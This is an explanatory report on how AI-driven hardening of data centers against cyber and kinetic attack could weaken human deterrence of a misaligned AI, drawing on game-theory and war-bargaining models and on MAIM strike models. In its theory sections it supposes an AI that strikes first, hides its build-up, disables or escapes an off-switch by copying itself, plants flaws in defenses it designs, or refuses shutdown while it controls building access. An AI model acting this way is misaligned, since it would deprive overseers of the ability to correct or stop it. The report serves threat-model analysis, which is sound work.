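# AI-driven hardening of data centers and networks against human cyber and kinetic attack

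## What people can attack in a data center, and what hardening means

A data center is a building or campus full of computers and the machinery that keeps them powered, cool and connected. The largest new ones train and run artificial intelligence (AI). An attacker can target the computers, the power supply, the cooling plant, the fiber-optic cables, the software or the staff. Hardening means any change that reduces the damage an attack does, by stopping it, absorbing it or speeding the recovery. Companies and governments already harden data centers, mostly by familiar means. AI systems have begun to take over parts of that work, and nobody yet knows how much they could reduce the damage.

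People facing a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) could try to deter it by threatening to attack the machines it runs on. That threat might give the AI a reason to deal with them peacefully, but the less damage an attack could do, the weaker that reason becomes.

### Inside a large AI data center

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that OpenAI's finished Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will need about as much electricity as Seattle (roughly one gigawatt), cover more ground than 450 soccer fields, and cost $32 billion to build and equip.

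The computers stand in halls, in racks a little over two meters tall. One standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculation, and uses over 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses a tenth of that. Fast internal networks connect the racks so that tens of thousands of chips can work on a single job. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, divides this computing environment into a computing zone, a storage zone, an access zone that handles requests and data from outside, and a management zone from which administrators configure and monitor the whole system. The access zone does far more work in an AI data center than in a scientific supercomputer, and Guo and Tomlinson consider it more exposed as a result.

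Electricity comes from the public grid, a gas-fired power plant on the site, or both. If that supply fails, batteries carry the load briefly, until backup generators, usually diesel, start. Nearly all the electricity that enters a server rack becomes heat. A liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to a water loop, which carries it to cooling equipment outdoors. Fiber-optic cables link the site to its users and to other data centers. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) describes the building's management programs, which track power use and find spare capacity for new equipment. Separate industrial controllers operate the pumps, power distribution and fire suppression.

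Losing any one of these supports can stop working servers. A 100-kilowatt rack that cannot shed its heat soon overheats, and either the chips slow down and switch off or the operator switches them off first. A specialist told the trade publication DatacenterDynamics that a cooling failure is much more critical in liquid-cooled systems than in air-cooled ones because heat builds up so quickly. In July 2026 a fault on the external grid disrupted the power equipment at a Google data center in the Netherlands, causing part of the cooling to fail. Google then shut down servers, storage and network switches to protect them from the heat. The disruption lasted 14 hours and 55 minutes, according to ServerNews' *Зона недоступности* (2026), a Russian-language account.

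A backup site helps only if someone switches to it. Over Thanksgiving 2025, the cooling failed at a data center near Chicago that houses the main computers of CME, one of the largest futures exchanges. Temperatures inside passed 100°F (38°C) despite freezing weather outside, and trading in everything from gold to interest rates stopped for about ten hours. CME had a backup facility near New York but chose not to use it because the information it had at the time indicated a brief outage, as Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) reported in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*. The building's owner later blamed staff and contractors for not following standard cold-weather procedures, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025).

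Such mistakes are common. In surveys by the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, 92% of respondents said human error had contributed at least slightly to their serious outages. Power problems were the main cause of 45% of the most recent outages with a real impact, though only 96 operators answered that question. Damage to outside fiber and cable was the leading cause of outages that reached the news in 2025. These figures, from *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), mostly describe accidents. They are a weak guide to deliberate attack, because an attacker can choose the moment and cause several failures together, while operators usually plan their backups around one failure at a time.

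The chips in an AI training run depend on each other, so one failed machine can halt weeks of work. Operators therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. After a failure, they can resume from the last checkpoint and lose only the work done since then. It is less clear how well the buildings would withstand a failure. Donnellan and colleagues note that companies built some large training sites quickly, using designs borrowed from cryptocurrency mining with little backup, though more recent sites seem to have more.

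### The attackers and their reach

Hackers get in through network connections, and a data center may have more of these than its owner realizes. Outside contractors often manage the building's systems remotely, and the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) warns that their connections can give access to a site's core operations. A hacker who reaches the power or cooling controls can stop the computers without accessing them. Hackers can also attack the utilities that supply the data center. In February 2024, US officials reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years, aiming to disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the think tank American Security Project, describes that case and an attack on a data center that served Russia's military and its energy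 and telecommunications companies. Hackers linked to Ukraine's security service claimed to have virtually destroyed that data center, though the only evidence is their own account.

NPSA defines an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorized purposes. The definition includes contractors, suppliers and customers as well as employees. Insiders can get to equipment that outsiders could reach only with armed force or a very good hack. They can act even before a site opens, because thousands of people from many firms help build it and nobody can vet them all thoroughly. According to industry surveys cited by the American Security Project, insiders cause five times as many breaches as outsiders. But most breaches are not sabotage, and US operators have no general duty to report intrusions, so the true rate of destructive insider attacks is unknown.

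Saboteurs can reach the edge of a site, the lines and pipes that supply it, and the people connected with it, but they lack insider access and military air power. The damage they cause tends to be local. Protesters have used homemade explosives against data centers, and Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) describes a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a local project.

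A kinetic attack uses physical force, such as a drone or missile strike. Armed forces can launch one against almost anything within range. Their ability to hit several sites in one night sets them apart from other attackers, because most backup arrangements assume that distant sites will not fail together.

Official advice has long treated destruction as the lesser risk. NPSA's *Data Centre Security* (2022), for example, rates destructive cyber and physical attacks as less likely than attacks aimed at data. Much of the security research on AI has a similar emphasis. A July 2026 framework from the research organization RAND sorts attackers into five levels by their ability to steal the know-how behind AI models. But theft leaves the computers running, and protection that would keep a secret from a foreign intelligence service may do nothing for the power supply, so these levels are a poor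 basis for estimating damage.

### Four levers

AI-designed cyber defense uses AI to find vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use), write patches that remove them, watch networks for intruders, or rebuild software with fewer flaws. It defends against hackers and, in part, against insiders who misuse their accounts, but it cannot stop a missile.

Automated physical security covers machines that detect, track or stop people, vehicles and drones. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), security consultant John Bekisz says that guards have begun to use AI to spot threats faster and that some sites use drones and robots for patrols. He also lists protective measures that don't need AI, such as blast-proof windows, fences and vehicle barriers.

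Redundancy is spare capacity, copies or routes that take over when something fails. Engineers write N for the equipment a site needs to run, so N+1 means one spare unit and 2N means two of everything. Duplicating a pump is cheap, but a fully fault-tolerant site would also need a second set of AI chips, according to the American Security Project. The chips are the most expensive part of the building, and with customers waiting for them, operators have a strong incentive to put the second set to work, which would leave it unavailable as a backup.

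Siting means choosing which country to build in, how far to build from an enemy or the next data center, and whether to build above or below ground. A bunker builder told Jones that, in the US, building in a hardened underground shelter costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as building on the surface, and takes over three years.

People pull all four levers without AI's help, which makes it harder to tell how much hardening is due to AI. A company can make its data center harder to damage by adding a fence or a second power line, neither of which involves AI. Some very sophisticated hardening doesn't involve AI either. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities with strict internal partitions, links that carry data in only one direction, and formal methods (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified), and argues that operators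 could build them now with proven technology. A useful test is to ask what would be missing if the AI were taken away. If a guard relies on cameras that raise automatic alerts, removing the AI would take away some minutes of warning, but the guard and the wall would remain.

A wall gives the same protection whoever designed it, so the distinction between human and AI-designed hardening matters more for forecasting than for the damage an attack does. The pace of human hardening depends on budgets, permits and construction crews, while AI-designed hardening could speed up as AI improves, at least where the work is mostly software.

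Hardening a data center does not have to affect authorized shutdown, in which an owner or government switches a system off through controls it lawfully holds. An operator who can still shut the system down this way has no need to attack the building. Hardening against outsiders becomes a problem for people only if they have lost that ability, or if the AI controls the defenses.

### Regions and availability zones

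Cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, spread redundant data centers across different locations. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest of them, divides the world into regions and each region into availability zones. AWS's *Availability Zones* defines a zone as one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. Zones in a region are up to about 100 kilometers apart, close enough for a customer to keep identical, constantly updated copies of its data in two of them with delays of a few milliseconds. They are also far enough apart that AWS expects no single power cut, water failure, fiber break, earthquake, fire, tornado or flood to disable both copies.

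That list does not include war. Missiles and drones easily cross 100 kilometers, and in March 2026 Iranian strikes disabled two of the three AWS zones in the United Arab Emirates at once (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Customers need a second region to protect against such an event, but AWS does not automatically copy their resources between regions, so they must arrange and pay for the copies themselves. The Dutch outage of July 2026 showed that Google had tied several of its own important services to a single data center while advising customers to spread theirs over several zones.

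Zones suit a bank's website or a chatbot better than AI training. A chatbot can run anywhere that has a copy of the model and enough chips. A large training run needs a huge block of tightly connected chips, so a checkpoint saved in another region is of little immediate use unless a block of similar size is free. Companies can split training among several sites, and Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, expects that they could link data centers by fiber once a single power plant can no longer supply the largest runs. This would spread the risk of an attack but also give each run more links that can break.

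### Lost compute-time

Comparing a hack that stops a data center for a day with a strike that wrecks one for a year requires a common unit. Lost compute-time is the share of computing capacity that an attack disables, multiplied by how long that share stays disabled:

lost compute-time = share disabled × time disabled

In an invented example, an attack disables 30% of a company's computing capacity for six months, so the company loses 0.30 × 6/12 = 0.15, or 15% of a year's computing. If hardening halves the capacity disabled to 15%, and better stocks of spare parts cut the repair time to two months, the loss falls to 0.15 × 2/12 = 0.025, or 2.5% of a year's computing.

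The two improvements multiply. Halving the hits alone would have cut the loss to 7.5%, and faster repair alone would have cut it to 5%, but together they cut it to a sixth of its original size. So a defender who cannot stop any missiles can still greatly reduce the loss by repairing quickly, provided the parts are available. In practice, capacity also returns gradually. If the lost 30% came back at an even rate over the six months, an average of 15% would be out of service during that time, and the loss would be 7.5% of a year's capacity.

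By this measure, even the famous accidents are tiny. The ten-hour outage at the Chicago-area data center halted trading from Tokyo to London, but it lasted only about 0.11% of the site's year. To reach 15% of a year, an attacker has to destroy things that take months to replace, or attack repeatedly. The attack also has to affect a large share of capacity. A 2026 inventory by Epoch AI covers 99 AI data centers whose computing equipment can draw a total of 15.7 gigawatts. Thirty percent of that is 4.7 gigawatts, equal to nearly five one-gigawatt sites.

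The percentage means little without the total it is measured against, since the same strike could remove a third of one company's capacity but only a hundredth of the world's. The measure also treats every hour of computing as equal, so it ignores whether the lost chips were idle or doing important work that week. It counts intact servers without power the same as burned ones, which is correct while the outage lasts. It leaves out the loss of training work done since the last checkpoint and of data with no second copy.

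## The theory of how hardening changes the price of conflict

Most deterrence theory comes from the Cold War. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial, which convinces the attacker that the attack will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the attack succeeds. According to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, both act on an enemy's intentions, while defense reduces what the enemy can do.

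People who threaten to destroy data centers if an AI turns hostile are mainly threatening punishment. Hardening the data centers weakens that threat. It also deters people by denial, because they have less reason to launch a strike they expect to fail. People can use denial too, by hardening the power grids, banks and laboratories that a hostile AI would want to seize or disable. Snyder warned that the two kinds of deterrence overlap, and they do here, because a strike on the computers an AI runs on would punish it and might also end its campaign.

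Yamashita explains that a state is usually less likely to carry out a threatened punishment than to defend itself, because it hesitates to use such destructive force and fears the response. He also gives a rule from the political scientist Alexander George: deterrence tends to hold when the chance of retaliation, multiplied by the aggressor's loss from it, exceeds the chance of no retaliation, multiplied by the aggressor's gain. Suppose the gain is 100 and the loss is 200. Deterrence then holds if the aggressor sees more than a one-in-three chance of retaliation. If hardening cuts the loss to 50, that chance must be more than two in three, so the threat has to be twice as believable to have the same effect.

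### When taking beats trading

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use a simple game-theory model to examine when humans and AIs would fight. They focus on AIs of moderate power, which people cannot reliably control but which could still lose a war. Under current law, such an AI is property, so its owner may modify or delete it at will, and it cannot own anything or enforce a deal.

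In Salib and Goldstein's game, a prisoner's dilemma, each side either attacks the other or ignores it. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would have been better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein propose to escape the dilemma by giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue, so that steady trade becomes worth more than conquest.

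Retaliation matters most once that trade exists, since without it the game already ends in conflict. Salib and Goldstein say that the outcome then depends on whether disempowering the other side has a higher expected value than continuing to cooperate. An AI would do better by expropriation, which means taking resources from humans by force or fraud, when

pV − C > T

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V is the value won, T is the value of trade, and C is the loss the AI should expect from retaliatory human attacks on its infrastructure. In this simple version, the AI suffers that loss whether or not it wins.

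With invented values of p = 0.9, V = 100 and T = 70, expropriation is worth 90 − C, which exceeds T when C is below 20. At C = 30, expropriation is worth 60, so the AI should trade. Suppose fewer hits and faster repairs then cut lost compute-time to a sixth, as in the earlier example. If C falls in proportion, it drops to 5, expropriation is worth 85, and the AI should stop trading.

Expropriation beats trade only when C is below pV − T, so hardening doesn't always matter. If p is only 0.7, this threshold is zero, and expropriation never beats trade however well protected the data centers are. The same is true if trade is worth 90. Hardening changes the choice only for an AI that would probably win anyway and that doesn't gain too much from trading with people.

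T could stay high for longer than expected. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at every task gains by leaving some to others. An AI might run a server farm better than people do, but if its computing time is worth more elsewhere, it should still pay people to run the farm. The argument fails if people need something the AI is short of, such as energy, because keeping them alive then costs more than their work is worth.

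They also argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before the costs of conflict stopped mattering. It would need to win with little loss and almost no risk, and so fast that losing humans had no time to destroy what it wanted to seize. Hardening could partly substitute for that power by making an AI safer from retaliation without making it smarter or better armed. But people could still lower V by wrecking the ports, factories and power plants the AI hoped to capture, which hardening its data centers would not protect.

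### Why a cheaper war need not mean war

The inequality treats T as fixed, but people who saw C falling could offer the AI a better deal. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how political scientists now generally understand war as a failure of bargaining, a view that largely goes back to *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). Fearon objects to explanations that stop at "the benefits of fighting exceeded the costs". Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should be a peaceful settlement that both prefer.

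In his example, two sides are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is therefore worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), and any split that gives both sides more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

If one side is hardened so that war costs it only $5, fighting is worth $45 to that side and still $30 to the other. A deal remains possible, but it now has to give the hardened side between $45 and $70. On this reasoning, the first effect of hardening is a worse bargain for people. If C were 5 in the earlier example, people would have to raise the value of trade from 70 to more than 85.

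Fearon's result requires that neither side enjoys gambling and that the sides can finely divide what they are disputing. Even then, he gives two main reasons why rational opponents might fail to reach a deal. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japan's leaders could not convince Russia of their strength by announcing it, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. This problem is especially bad in cyber conflict, because a hacker who proves that a secret vulnerability exists gives the defender a chance to patch it.

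Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects humans and AIs to disagree about strength unusually often. Test scores don't translate into a chance of victory, researchers have little insight into how AI systems reach their decisions, and there are no past wars to learn from. Many people may also assume that an AI will always be docile.

Hardening makes such mistakes more likely to cause war. In the $100 example, suppose each side believes it has a 65% chance of winning, though they can't both be right. If war costs each side $20, each demands at least $45, so they can still agree. If hardening cuts one side's cost to $5, that side demands at least $60 while the other still demands $45. Together they demand at least $105, so no split satisfies both and they go to war.

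### The commitment problem

Fearon's other reason is that the two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal they both like.

Suppose everyone agrees that C is 50 today and will be 5 in three years. Expropriation is worth 40 to the AI now, less than the 70 it gets from trade, so it stays peaceful. In three years expropriation will be worth 85, so the AI gains by waiting. This gives people a reason to act early, while an attack or the threat of one is still effective. The AI could promise never to exploit its later safety, but nobody could enforce the promise. An AI that expects people to act early also has a reason to strike first or hide what it is building.

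Fearon points out that the weakening side need not fear a future attack. It may fight now because it dreads the peace terms it would have to accept later. In his model, a preventive attack pays when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, c is what war costs the declining side, and δ is how much weight each side gives to the next period compared with the current one. Hardening enters through p₂, because an AI that keeps its computers is more likely to win. If δ is 0.9 and the AI's chance rises from 50% to 60%, attacking early pays for people at any cost below four periods' worth of everything in dispute. That is a lot of war for a ten-point shift. The model probably exaggerates, since it lets the rising side dictate terms, but it shows why patient opponents can fight over changes that look small.

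Goldstein gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, a preventive attack meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. He also cites research suggesting that sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones, which leave more time to negotiate. Physical hardening is mostly gradual. A bunker takes years to build, and outsiders can often see the work. Software defenses can improve in days without outsiders noticing, so AI-designed cyber defense seems more likely to cause a sudden shift, at least for attacks by hackers.

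A rising power can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its own strength. Fearon notes that European states which gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. An AI, or the company that owns it, could similarly leave some of its computing exposed to attack. Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 suggestion to publish lists of penalties for acts of war. Each human city might be matched to a computing cluster that the AI would lose if it attacked the city. Such a list would do little to deter the AI once the clusters were too hard to hit.

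Hardening can also make peace more stable, because a side that can survive a first strike gives its opponent less reason to launch one. Suppose the AI wins 60% of the time if it attacks first but 30% if people do, and fighting causes each side losses worth 20% of what is at stake. By Fearon's formula, peace holds only if the AI's share is between 40% and 50%. Suppose hardening then raises the AI's chance of winning after a human first strike to 50% and cuts its losses from fighting to 5%. Peace now holds if its share is between 55% and 70%. The wider range makes peace easier to keep, but every deal in it is worse for people than any deal in the old range. If this is right, the danger is greatest while hardening is still under way.

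### Strikes, bluffs and rival AIs

Besides bombing or hacking an AI, people could refuse to repair its machines, sell it parts or deliver its fuel. If the AI would lose 25 from this on the scale used above, C could never fall below 25 however well its data centers and networks were hardened, and trade would always be the better choice for the AI. (C excludes the ordinary business the AI loses by turning hostile, which the inequality already counts in T.) This objection is strong as long as AIs depend on human workers and on suppliers of chips and equipment. It weakens if robots take over the work or if the AI has large stockpiles. A boycott would also fail if too many people broke it, and an AI could pay some of them to do so.

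A different objection is that people might not dare to retaliate. C is the damage retaliation would do multiplied by the chance that it happens. If the damage is 60 and the chance is 50%, C is 30 and the AI trades. If the chance falls to 25%, C is 15 and expropriation becomes the AI's better option, even without any hardening. There are good reasons to doubt that people would retaliate. Goldstein observes that data centers may stand inside cities, where an attack could kill many civilians. The same cloud regions also serve banks and other businesses, so people would be destroying part of their own economy. Western Europeans similarly doubted during the Cold War that the United States would risk its own cities to defend theirs.

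Salib and Goldstein suggest threatening something that AIs value more than people do. Their example is an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. They think this might set people back only modestly, since most ordinary computing uses other hardware. As ordinary work comes to depend on AI, carrying out the threat will harm people more, which will make it less credible.

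A threat can also fail because the AI expects the punishment anyway. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal penalties cannot deter an AI that already expects people to shut it down. In the invented example, if the AI sees an even chance that people will end the trade and delete it however well it behaves, trade is worth 35 to it instead of 70, and it gains more from expropriation even when C is as high as 50. Retaliation deters the AI only if people can also credibly promise to leave a peaceful AI alone.

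Another assumption is that "the AI" is one actor with one estimate of C. Salib and Goldstein defend this, at least for the first AI with broadly human abilities, because millions of copies with identical goals could act as one. Goldstein allows for other arrangements, from a swarm of identical agents to a union or government of different AIs. He thinks the structure of the game matters more than that of the players.

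That seems too hasty for retaliation. If nine AIs put C at 30 and a tenth puts it at 15, only the tenth has a reason to attack, so whether there is a war depends on the lowest estimate. But an AI acting alone would have a smaller chance of success, and with p at 0.5 and C at 15, expropriation is worth only 35. The other nine would also have a reason to stop it if human retaliation threatened their machines too. Hardening those machines would weaken that reason, and so would a policy of retaliating against all AIs alike, because the peaceful ones would gain nothing by staying out.

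### The same walls protect people

A fence that keeps out a government's soldiers also keeps out thieves, and a software patch that blocks people trying to stop a misaligned AI also blocks criminals and foreign spies. Criminals and hostile states already attack computer systems, whereas a war with an AI is only a possibility, so most hardening is worth having for protection against existing attacks alone. More reliable data centers also make trade with AIs more valuable, which raises T.

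*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two mechanisms to countries racing to build superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds. Hardened data centers might discourage such an attack, but they would also undermine Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal for states to deter one another's dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage.

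The effect of hardening depends heavily on whose systems become harder to attack. If AI-designed defenses protect only the AI's own data centers and cut C from 30 to 10, the value of expropriation rises from 60 to 80, which exceeds the 70 from trade. If the same defenses also protect hospitals, power grids and government networks, and lower the AI's chance of success, p, from 90% to 75%, expropriation is worth only 65, less than trade. Spreading good defenses widely could therefore cancel the danger of hardening data centers. But a misaligned AI might leave flaws for itself in the defenses it designs for others, in which case p would fall less than people thought.

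### Authorized shutdown

Salib and Goldstein count shutting down, retraining and fighting an AI as human "attacks", because each would stop it from pursuing its goals. But hardening obstructs only attacks from outside. Authorized operators already have access, and hardening may even help them by keeping out anyone who wants to interfere.

Hardening a data center can work against its owner if the AI also runs the security and the controls. Suppose the AI decides who may enter the building, manages the passwords on the administrators' network and operates the power equipment. The owner still has the legal right to switch it off but needs its cooperation to do so. If the AI refuses, the owner has to break in as an outside attacker would, and every improvement in the defenses makes that harder. The problem is much smaller if the AI designed the defenses but doesn't control access.

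A shutdown system can be useful even if it usually fails. Salib and Goldstein note that an imperfect off-switch would keep conflict costly for an AI. In the running example, a switch that works 30% of the time, and ends the AI's attempt when it does, lowers the chance of success from 90% to 63%. Expropriation is then worth at most 63, which is less than trade even if the complete loss of retaliation reduces C to zero. The calculation assumes that the AI can't disable the switch beforehand or escape it by running copies elsewhere, but a capable AI would presumably try both.

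Getting an AI to accept such a switch after it has become powerful would be hard. Goldstein calls this a bargain over power itself, because an AI that agrees to a switch is weaker in every later negotiation. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things that seem indivisible, such as a switch that someone either holds or doesn't, are really commitment problems. On that view, the AI would object because it can't trust people with the power the switch gives them. People can avoid that negotiation by building the controls before the AI becomes powerful and never handing them over.

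### The number that theory cannot supply

In theory, hardening lowers C, but whether this changes the outcome depends on where C starts. In the example, a fall from 25 to 15 turns a trading partner into an enemy, while a larger fall from 90 to 30 changes nothing. Theory alone can't provide the real value of C. It depends partly on how much computing people could disable and for how long, which has to be estimated from strike models, exercises and records of actual attacks.

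C also depends on how much lost computing matters to the AI. Losing a year of it might matter little to an AI that plans over centuries, while losing a month could be fatal to one racing a rival. The same damage could therefore produce different values of C for the two AIs, even though they lost the same compute-time. Nobody knows how to measure an AI's patience from outside.

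## Strike models and crisis exercises: estimates of the damage humans could do

The fullest estimates of the damage people could do to AI computing come from work on rivalry between states. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy", which argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate by the think tank IAPS, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important domain. A state that had it alone might find a way to defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, so the rivals would try to sabotage the project first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either side would have been destroyed if it had launched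 a nuclear attack.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that sabotage, from quietly spoiling a training run to bombing a data center, is relatively easy. They argue that the largest data centers take up too much space and produce too much heat to put underground easily, that security at most AI companies was lax at the time of writing, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They expect these weaknesses to last for a while because fixing them would take time and money that a developer needs to keep up with competitors.

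AI-designed cyber defense could undermine part of this argument. If AI systems can find and fix software flaws with little effort, developers would no longer have to choose between speed and security against hackers, though their data centers would still be just as large and hot.

### Why the threat might fail

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find it weaker on almost every point. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a rival has no obvious moment to act. Nuclear retaliation would almost certainly devastate its target, whereas the owner of a bombed data center can rebuild it, move the training elsewhere or build underground. The attacker would also risk a war. US nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney think China's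 leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison is misleading because MAIM works by preemption. States would sabotage a project before it succeeded, so they would not need weapons that could survive a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to explain the difference. In its model of a nuclear standoff, striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

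(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from a nuclear war and I is the fixed cost of acting. With invented values of D = 1,000 and I = 10, the prize must exceed about 122 if a first strike works 90% of the time, but 9,100 if it works only 10% of the time. Nuclear forces that are hard to destroy therefore discourage a first strike. The paper argues that the loser of an AI race has no such protection, because the winner's AI would dominate it in every field. If that is right, a state has to act before its rival succeeds or not at all.

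Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whose criticism Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise the harder problem that a state that gives in to the threat has to halt its project, which is also the main thing it risks losing by carrying on. Suppose the project is worth 100 and sabotage would succeed 80% of the time. Carrying on is then worth 20, minus any other harm the attack does, while stopping is worth nothing. The state should carry on unless that other harm exceeds 20. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, since it could push a determined rival toward less dangerous methods and force it to spend on protection instead of research.

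A threat against an AI avoids this problem if people punish only hostile acts, because a peaceful AI would keep its computers.

Hardening makes all these threats harder to carry out, and writers on MAIM disagree about whether to welcome it. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Protecting projects only against hackers could therefore make a crisis worse by removing the options least likely to start a war.

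Wildeford and Delaney, on the other hand, suggest that the United States could harden its projects, hide their progress and threaten massive retaliation, though they call this risky. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, prefer a less aggressive version, with a more resilient AI industry and better defenses against AI-enabled weapons, so that the country avoids disaster however the technology develops. The US government has not yet settled the matter. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI systems would fill a significant gap.

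### How the strike model works

Much of this disagreement is about how long an attack would delay a project. A 2026 quantitative model estimates the delay from strikes on American and Chinese computing.

The model begins with the amount of effective computing a country needs to reach a given milestone, such as superintelligence. The milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Effective computing increases with better software as well as more chips. If a new method can train an equally good AI with half the calculations, every existing chip counts as two.

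The model then forecasts how much computing power each country will have. It takes worldwide growth from a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean and uses Epoch AI's data to divide the total between countries and between large and small sites. China starts with about 14% of the world's computing power. Its share falls to 9% by the time of the strike because the model assumes the United States will have partly closed the routes by which Chinese companies import, smuggle or remotely use advanced chips.

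Software progress also depends on computing, because researchers, and increasingly AI systems, need chips to run experiments. Destroying chips therefore reduces the computing available for training and slows the discovery of methods that would have made the surviving chips more useful. The model uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of how strongly computing drives software progress.

Finally, the model removes the computing that an attack would destroy and runs the forecast again. The delay is how much later the country reaches the milestone with the attack than without it.

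| What the attackers destroy | Effect on the date of superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 50–90% of installed computing, once | Very little delay |
| The factories that make and package advanced chips | A peak delay almost ten times as long, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Both | A similar peak delay that shrinks more slowly as superintelligence approaches |
| Both, followed by 90% of all new computing every month | The longest delay |

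An attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by no more than three years in any scenario. The author roughly estimates a delay of one to five years across all the scenarios.

### Why destroyed computing comes back

Destroying even 90% of installed computing has a weak effect because the total is growing so fast. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing and the total doubles every year. An attack destroys 90 units, but construction continues as planned. The country passes its pre-attack level after about 11 months. A year after the attack it has 110 units instead of 200, and after three years it has 710 instead of 800. It reaches 800 units less than two months later than it would have without the attack.

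This simplified example leaves out the damage to software research, which the strike model includes, but it shows why delay and lost compute-time can give very different impressions of the same attack. On average, 65% of the computing planned for the first year is missing, yet the country reaches its later goal almost on time.

The value of hardening also depends on the measure. If hardening halved the destruction to 45 units, the delay in reaching 800 units would fall from nearly two months to about one, a small difference in a race lasting years. But the country would have 55 units the morning after the attack instead of 10, so hardening would matter most to a defender that needed its computers that week.

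Hardening would also matter more if the attacks continued. In the model's harshest scenario, the attackers stop most chips from being made and then destroy most of those that reach a data center. If a tenth of the planned chips were made and a tenth of those survived, the defender would end up with 1% of the chips it had planned. Each loss does more harm as the remaining computing power approaches zero, so a defender that saved even a modest fraction would avoid the most damaging losses.

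Damage from attacks on chip production lasts longer because very few factories make the most advanced chips. Destroying those factories could remove more than 90% of future computing power for several years. But the attackers would have to act before the defender had installed most of the chips it needed, when they would have little evidence that superintelligence was near. By the time AI systems were powerful enough to convince a government of the danger, the best time to attack the chip supply would probably have passed.

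*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes similar time pressure in agreements to limit AI. It calculates how long after discovering a violation a country can still respond. This margin is the time the country would need to catch up with the cheating rival, minus the delay in putting a response into effect. If catching up takes ten months and the response takes four, for example, the country has six months to spare. The paper finds that this margin shrinks as computing grows.

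An attack on chip supply could also start the war its planners hoped to avoid, since much of chip production is in Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would by itself make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

### Concentrating what survives

After an attack on its data centers, a government could seize the surviving computing power and give it to its leading AI company. In the strike model, the government hands over 90% of what survives and of everything built later, and the company uses all of it for AI research. This almost cancels the effect of the combined attack on data centers and chip factories. After some of the smaller attacks, the leading company can end up ahead of where it would have been without them.

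Suppose the leading company starts with a quarter of the country's computing (an invented figure). The model assumes that 37% of its computing serves customers, which leaves 63% for research, or about 16% of the national total. An attack then destroys 80% of the country's computing. If nine-tenths of what survives goes to the company's research, that is 18% of the original total, which is more than its research had before the attack.

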